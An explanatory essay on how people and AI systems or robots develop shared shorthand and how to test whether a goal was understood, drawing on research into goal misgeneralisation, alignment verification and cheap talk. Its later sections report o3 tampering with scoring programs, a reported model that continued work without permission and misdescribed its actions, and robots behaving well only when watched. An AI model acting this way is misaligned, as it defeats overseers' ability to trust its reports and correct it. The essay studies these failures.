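Players also adapted to the computer. "Remove the red ones" became "Remove red", and people who had used both "remove" and "discard" settled on one. One person taught the computer Polish, and five invented languages of their own. Players who described the arrangement they wanted, such as "red orange red", did badly, probably because the computer could learn only names for actions. Someone teaching a machine a private language therefore needs some idea of what the machine can do, and should avoid synonyms.

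### Models that keep giving full descriptions

Today's models already know human languages, but they rarely develop shorthand by themselves. Researchers usually test this with repeated reference games, in which a speaker repeatedly describes the same few pictures to the same listener. People's descriptions get shorter and settle on a few words. Hua and Artzi found that none of five models from 2023 and 2024 did this unprompted, and three of them wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. They point out that a model feels no effort when it writes, so it has no reason of its own to be brief.

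Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested GPT-5.2 in conversations about 12 baskets over four rounds. Pairs of people used about 75 fewer words with each round, while their accuracy rose by 4 points. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. Its descriptions got shorter but reused less of the earlier wording, so their brevity alone didn't show that the pair had developed a shared code. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning to keep its replies quick, which may have hurt its performance.

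In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) paired each model with a copy of itself. Given a general instruction to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs averaged 710, with only modest reductions over five rounds. A prompt with an explicit instruction to keep shortening descriptions cut these averages by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. By the last round with this prompt, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three words per basket and was 97.5 per cent accurate. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction to keep shortening descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

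Prompting for brevity may not work as well when the partner is a person. In an earlier study by Jones and colleagues that both papers discuss, pairs of models improved with practice, but pairs of one person and one model did poorly even when the model was told to be concise. Two copies of the same model probably pick out the same features of a basket, so one copy can interpret the other's first label. A person may pick out different features, so the pair may need a few exchanges to agree on a label.

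### Training a model to be brief

Training can reward a model for using fewer words, an incentive it otherwise lacks. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues had one model write four descriptions of each picture and another guess which picture each one meant. They then trained the first model to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. With photographs, the trained model's messages to people became up to 41 per cent shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15 per cent. By the fourth time a photo came up, people responded 52 per cent faster than they did to a model that hadn't adapted.

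Training for both success and brevity mattered. A model trained only for success wrote messages that got 7 per cent longer over the game, and a simulated listener did close to chance with messages from a model trained only for brevity.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used examples from people instead. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something again in fewer words, and trained models to do the same. In a word-guessing game, one model's messages shrank from 42 characters to 31, while people's messages were down to 17 by the end. The figure for people excludes about a third of the participants, who kept changing their wording and had probably misread the instructions.

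### Signals that start with no meaning

The neural networks that Yu and colleagues trained started with meaningless symbols rather than human words they could shorten. The teacher and student were trained together over 128,000 games until the student could act on the teacher's messages. Performance improved as messages grew longer, up to about ten symbols. Symbols and demonstrations worked about equally well when messages were short, but longer messages helped symbols more than demonstrations.

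This training doesn't reward a pair for using symbols that outsiders can understand. One pair could use a symbol for "red is good" that another pair uses for "squares are bad". To interpret the messages, a person would have to compare many of them with the objects and rewards in each game, and even that might fail if the code has no simple translation. An outsider has many more clues to the meaning when a pair shortens English.

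### What shorthand costs everyone else

The person's shorthand is less useful to a visitor who must ask the robot for something, or to someone who reads the robot's records to check what it has done. Researchers can measure how much less useful it is by giving the messages to a receiver that missed the earlier rounds. Hua and Artzi did this with messages that people had written to each other about sets of four similar photos, showing models each message without its history.

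| Model without the history | Correct on first-round messages | Correct on sixth-round messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 72.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.4% | 55.5% |

The drop was small, between 1.4 and 3.7 points. Six rounds of shortening evidently left enough ordinary English for a newcomer to use. The drop would probably be larger for names like "crocodile", which one pair in the LEGO study used for the C-shaped tower.

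The conversation history helped much more than longer messages did. In a version that showed the photos once and kept the whole conversation, GPT-4 and Claude eventually reached 100 per cent accuracy. But each photo kept the same label throughout, so the models could have matched new messages to old ones without looking at the photos.

A human overseer may have the full record of a conversation but be unable to ask questions. Zeng and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which people who only overheard a conversation identified fewer of the objects being discussed than the partner who took part. In a more recent version, models that read such conversations did worse than the human overhearers and didn't improve over the rounds. If an AI system monitors other agents' messages, its work may therefore need to be checked too.

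*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same concern in codes that models develop for a task, evaluating both how efficient the codes are and how hard they are for outside observers to interpret. Differences in vocabulary, like those between pairs in the tower study, are a weaker measure of this difficulty, because one pair might say "cross" and another "T" for the same tower, and a newcomer could understand both.

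Several choices in training and design can keep shorthand readable. The simplest is to start from ordinary language and shorten messages by dropping words instead of inventing new ones, as the model trained by Vaduguru and colleagues mostly did. However, its human listeners had followed the game from the start, so their quick responses don't show that a newcomer would have understood the messages. Another option is to include people while the shorthand is forming. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which groups that mixed people and language models developed conventions closer to human ones.

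A system should also detect when its listener is new. Hua, Wang and Artzi trained their models to use the full description the first time they mentioned something, so that they wouldn't use shorthand before there was anything to base it on. A robot could apply the same rule to each person it talks to, and record the full meaning beside every shorthand request.

Designers could also train the speaker to prefer the shortest message that both its partner and a newcomer without their shared history would understand. Suppose all eight mugs are on the shelf and the robot tells another robot which one to fetch. "The usual" works for a partner, but a newcomer would have a one-in-eight chance of picking the right mug. "Small blue" leaves the newcomer with two mugs, one of them chipped. The speaker would choose "small blue whole", which is one word longer but identifies the mug without any shared history.

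## Testing whether the goal got through

A robot can bring the right mug every morning for a month without having learned what the person wants. If the small blue whole mug always stands at the left end of the shelf, "bring the small blue whole mug" and "bring whatever is at the left end" lead to the same behaviour every day. A person who initially thought the two rules equally likely should be just as unsure after thirty correct deliveries. Demonstrations are ambiguous to a robot for the same reason, but here the person is inferring the rule from the robot's behaviour.

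### Right behaviour, wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an artificial agent can keep its skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. An agent that died or got stuck would show a failure of capability instead.

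In another of their games, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

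However, no single percentage works for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, can do badly there. If scores range from 0 to 1 and only 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which leaves only a weak training signal to correct it. Standard training needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels in two of their three tasks and about 1 per cent in the third.

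Agents can also have consistent preferences about things they never had to choose between in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Most learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, scored each object based on some of the agent's choices, and used the scores to predict the rest. For about 90 per cent of pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

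Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. A sender therefore can't assume that a learner will always favour the same kind of feature.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. A robot that spent a year fetching red bowls for its previous owner might still favour red things, and tests with blue and white mugs would not reveal this preference. Brown and Young used small mazes, one type of network and one training run per agent, so their results are better evidence that old goals can persist than of how often they do in other systems.

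### Asking before acting

The easiest check is to ask the receiver to restate the goal in its own words. If a person tells a robot to sort a box of mugs and keep the whole ones, and it replies "I'll keep the small ones", she can correct it before it discards anything. If it only repeats her sentence, she learns that it heard the words but not how it interpreted them.

A good restatement is stronger evidence of understanding from a person than from a language model. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But after a correct definition,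 they failed 40 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example and editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. Newer models may do better, but a correct restatement doesn't guarantee that the receiver can apply the rule.

The next step is to ask for verdicts on particular cases, such as "would you keep this one?" This is safer than letting the robot sort the mugs, but it can miss errors if the person chooses the cases badly. Suppose the robot has the right rule for seven of the eight mug types and the wrong one for the eighth. If she picks each test mug at random, with all types equally likely, the chance that $n$ trials miss the error is

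$$P(\text{miss}) = \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^n$$

With five trials chosen at random, she has a 51 per cent chance of missing it, and with ten she has a 26 per cent chance. She would need 23 to bring the chance below 5 per cent. If she tries each type once instead, she is certain to find it within eight trials.

That certainty depends on the robot being consistent. If it gets the eighth type wrong only half the time, trying each type once misses the error half the time, and trying each type four times still misses it 6 per cent of the time. Testing every type also becomes impractical as features are added, because ten yes-or-no features would make 1,024 types.

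### Choosing cases that separate the rules

With too many types to try them all, the person can pick cases on which the likely misunderstandings give different answers. Suppose she taught the robot with two mugs, keeping a small blue whole one and discarding a large white chipped one. Of the 32 rules that need at most two feature words, nine fit both examples. Testing the robot on the same two mugs again would tell her nothing, since all nine rules give the same answers. Two different mugs are enough to single out the right rule:

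| Rule the robot may have learned | Large white whole mug | Small blue chipped mug |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole ones (correct) | Keep | Discard |
| Small; blue; small and blue; small or blue | Discard | Keep |
| Small and whole; blue and whole | Discard | Discard |
| Small or whole; blue or whole | Keep | Keep |

The pattern of wrong answers also suggests how to correct the robot. If it keeps both mugs, for instance, it has learned to keep whole mugs but not to reject damaged ones.

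This method tests only for the misunderstandings she thought of. If all 256 possible rules are considered, 16 still fit all four mugs. One is "keep the whole ones except the small white ones", which she might never have considered.

A computer search can help find cases that nobody thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program look for levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program gives it more of those levels. The researchers proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also scores close to the maximum on any mix of the levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

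They used the search to choose training levels, but a tester could use it to choose test cases. Either use requires a reliable score for unusual cases, so someone must already know the right behaviour in those cases. Both also require a good estimate of the best possible score. The strongest method used the exact value of that best score. When the same method estimated it from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training on the game with keys and chests.

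### Watching it act

The robot may give correct verdicts and still not act on them, so the last step is to watch it work in conditions that differ from the lessons. The person can move the small blue mug away from the left end of the shelf, try another cupboard, or watch from outside the room. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a failure.

A success rate means little unless she knows how often a receiver with the wrong goal would succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may have come only from getting past monsters and lava more reliably. In the kitchen, if four of the eight mugs would satisfy the request, a robot that picks at random succeeds half the time.

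A robot can pass every test and still fail on rare occasions. One that fails on 14 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row. A robot may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, and supervised trials would not reveal this, however many there were.

### Proving that two goals match

Under strict assumptions, a short test can prove that a robot's goal is acceptable. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design such a test, like a driving test, that would work for any robot. They count a robot as exactly aligned in an environment if everything optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the person's. They assume that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses.

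To build the test, they compare each best action with each worse one and write down the difference between the features the two would lead to. With these differences as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$, a robot with weights $w'$ passes if every entry of the product is positive:

$$\Delta w' > 0$$

Suppose a shelf holds three blue mugs: one small and whole, one large and whole, and one small and chipped. The person wants the small whole one, so the robot passes if its weight for small is positive and its weight for chipped is negative. Two questions are enough to check this: whether it prefers small mugs to large ones, and whole mugs to chipped ones, when everything else is equal. These questions don't cover colour, so a robot that dislikes blue could pass and then bring a white mug from a different shelf.

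Brown and colleagues prove that such tests work if the tester can read the robot's weights or ask about its rewards, about the long-run value it expects from actions, or about its preferences between courses of action. Watching what the robot does in each situation can't prove exact alignment, because it might act differently the next time. They also prove that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward function. But the tester must be able to construct any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, which nobody can do in a real kitchen.

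The tests based on weights and on preferences made no mistakes in simulated grid worlds. In a simulated driving task with a simulated person, one test was perfectly accurate with only six questions. In a pilot study, however, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 per cent accurate. The guarantees are therefore useful mainly for showing what a test would need, including accurate answers from the robot for all the question-based tests.

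### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the robot brings the person a chipped mug. It may have misunderstood the goal, it may have understood but been unable to reach the right mug, or it may have understood and done something else anyway. Better instructions would fix a misunderstanding but would do little for a weak arm. Two checks help her tell these failures apart:

| Failure | When she asks which mug she wants | When she tells it to lift that exact mug |
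|---|---|---|
| Goal not understood | It identifies the wrong one | It lifts the mug |
| Understood, but unable to carry it out | It identifies the right one | It fails |
| Understood, but not followed | It identifies the right one | It lifts the mug |

A robot can have more than one of these problems at once. It can also fail to follow a goal without any wish to disobey. The robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested registered the name of the new object but usually went to the familiar one, apparently out of something like habit.

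METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes raised its score by tampering with the scoring program instead of doing the task. This cheating seems to have had different causes in different cases. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match what users intended, which looks more like misunderstanding.

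On the task where METR tried clearer instructions, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that mattered in the real world. This is fairly good evidence that misunderstanding the request wasn't the main problem there. However, METR asked o3 about its plan only after o3 had made it, so a "no" shows that the model could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it took the conflict into account while planning. METR also suggests that models may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

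A more recent case, which is harder to classify, is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks.

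Any of the three failures could explain this. Astra may not have understood where its authority ended, especially if the instructions didn't say. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested rarely kept to unstated limits. Or Astra may have understood the limits at first but lost track of them, or of its own actions, during a long task. Or training it to persist may have led it to put finishing the task ahead of limits it could have stated correctly.

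The reports of deceptive behaviour point towards the last explanation. But if the model described its work inaccurately, that shows deception only if it had the correct information. It would help to know whether the instructions stated the limits, whether the model could repeat them just before it crossed them, and whether it respected the same limits on shorter tasks, but the published accounts don't include this information. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still plans to investigate what caused the decline.

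### When words are cheap

When a person asks a robot about its goal, the robot becomes the sender, and it may have a reason to mislead her if its interests differ from hers. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and can choose it freely, whatever the truth is.

Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that if a sender always wants the same response, such as approval, the receiver can't learn anything from its messages. Every robot that wants approval will say "I'll stay within the limits", whatever its real goal. Full honesty is possible when the sender and receiver want the same outcome. Even then, it is also stable for the sender to send meaningless messages and the receiver to ignore them, so shared interests don't guarantee that any information gets through.

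Between these extremes, a sender can be believable if it is vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender whose interests partly differ from the receiver's in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a coffee-machine maker's app knows how much descaler the machine needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 litre. The household's robot wants to buy exactly that amount, while the maker wants it to buy 0.1 litres more. The robot can't trust a claim of exactly 0.5 litres, because the app would also claim 0.5 if the true amount were 0.4.

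The app can still credibly say which of several ranges the amount falls in. If $b$ is the extra amount the maker wants and $\theta_n$ is the boundary between two ranges, then in Wolitzky's worked version of the model

$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

With $b = 0.1$, the app can truthfully report whether the machine needs less or more than 0.3 litres. The robot then buys the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65 litres. When the need is exactly 0.3, the maker wants the robot to buy 0.4 litres. Both purchases are 0.25 litres away from that amount, so the maker has no reason to lie. If $b$ is 0.05, the app can credibly distinguish three ranges. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, its messages are worthless.

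A buyer should ask a seller to compare products instead of rating them, because the comparison is more likely to be honest. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products, wants the buyer to take either one, and knows how much each is worth to the buyer. The buyer would have no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has nothing to gain by lying about which is better. Telling the buyer this raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and leaves both parties better off.

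Messages become more believable when lying carries a penalty. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies senders who can combine cheap talk, which they can falsify without penalty, with messages that carry a penalty if falsified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, the receiver can verify what the sender says, so the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

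A demonstration is better evidence than words if a dishonest sender loses more by giving it than an honest one does. Suppose a company says its robot can carry mugs safely, and a sale is worth £50 to it. The buyer asks the robot to carry 20 mugs, with the company paying £10 for each one it breaks. A good robot that breaks 1 per cent of mugs would cost the company £2 on average, and a bad one that breaks 30 per cent would cost £60. Only a company with a good robot would expect to gain from the demonstration. Charging every company a £20 fee instead wouldn't help the buyer tell good robots from bad ones, because both kinds of company would pay it.

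A robot can't easily fake skill in this way, but it may easily fake good intentions for the length of a test. Suppose its own goal favours saving time, and it could save a minute per mug by not rinsing. Rinsing ten mugs while the person watches takes only ten extra minutes, which it can soon recover once she stops watching. Unannounced checks make this strategy less attractive. If she checks one mug in ten and the robot can't predict which, skipping the rinse is no longer worthwhile once the penalty for each unrinsed mug she finds exceeds ten minutes.
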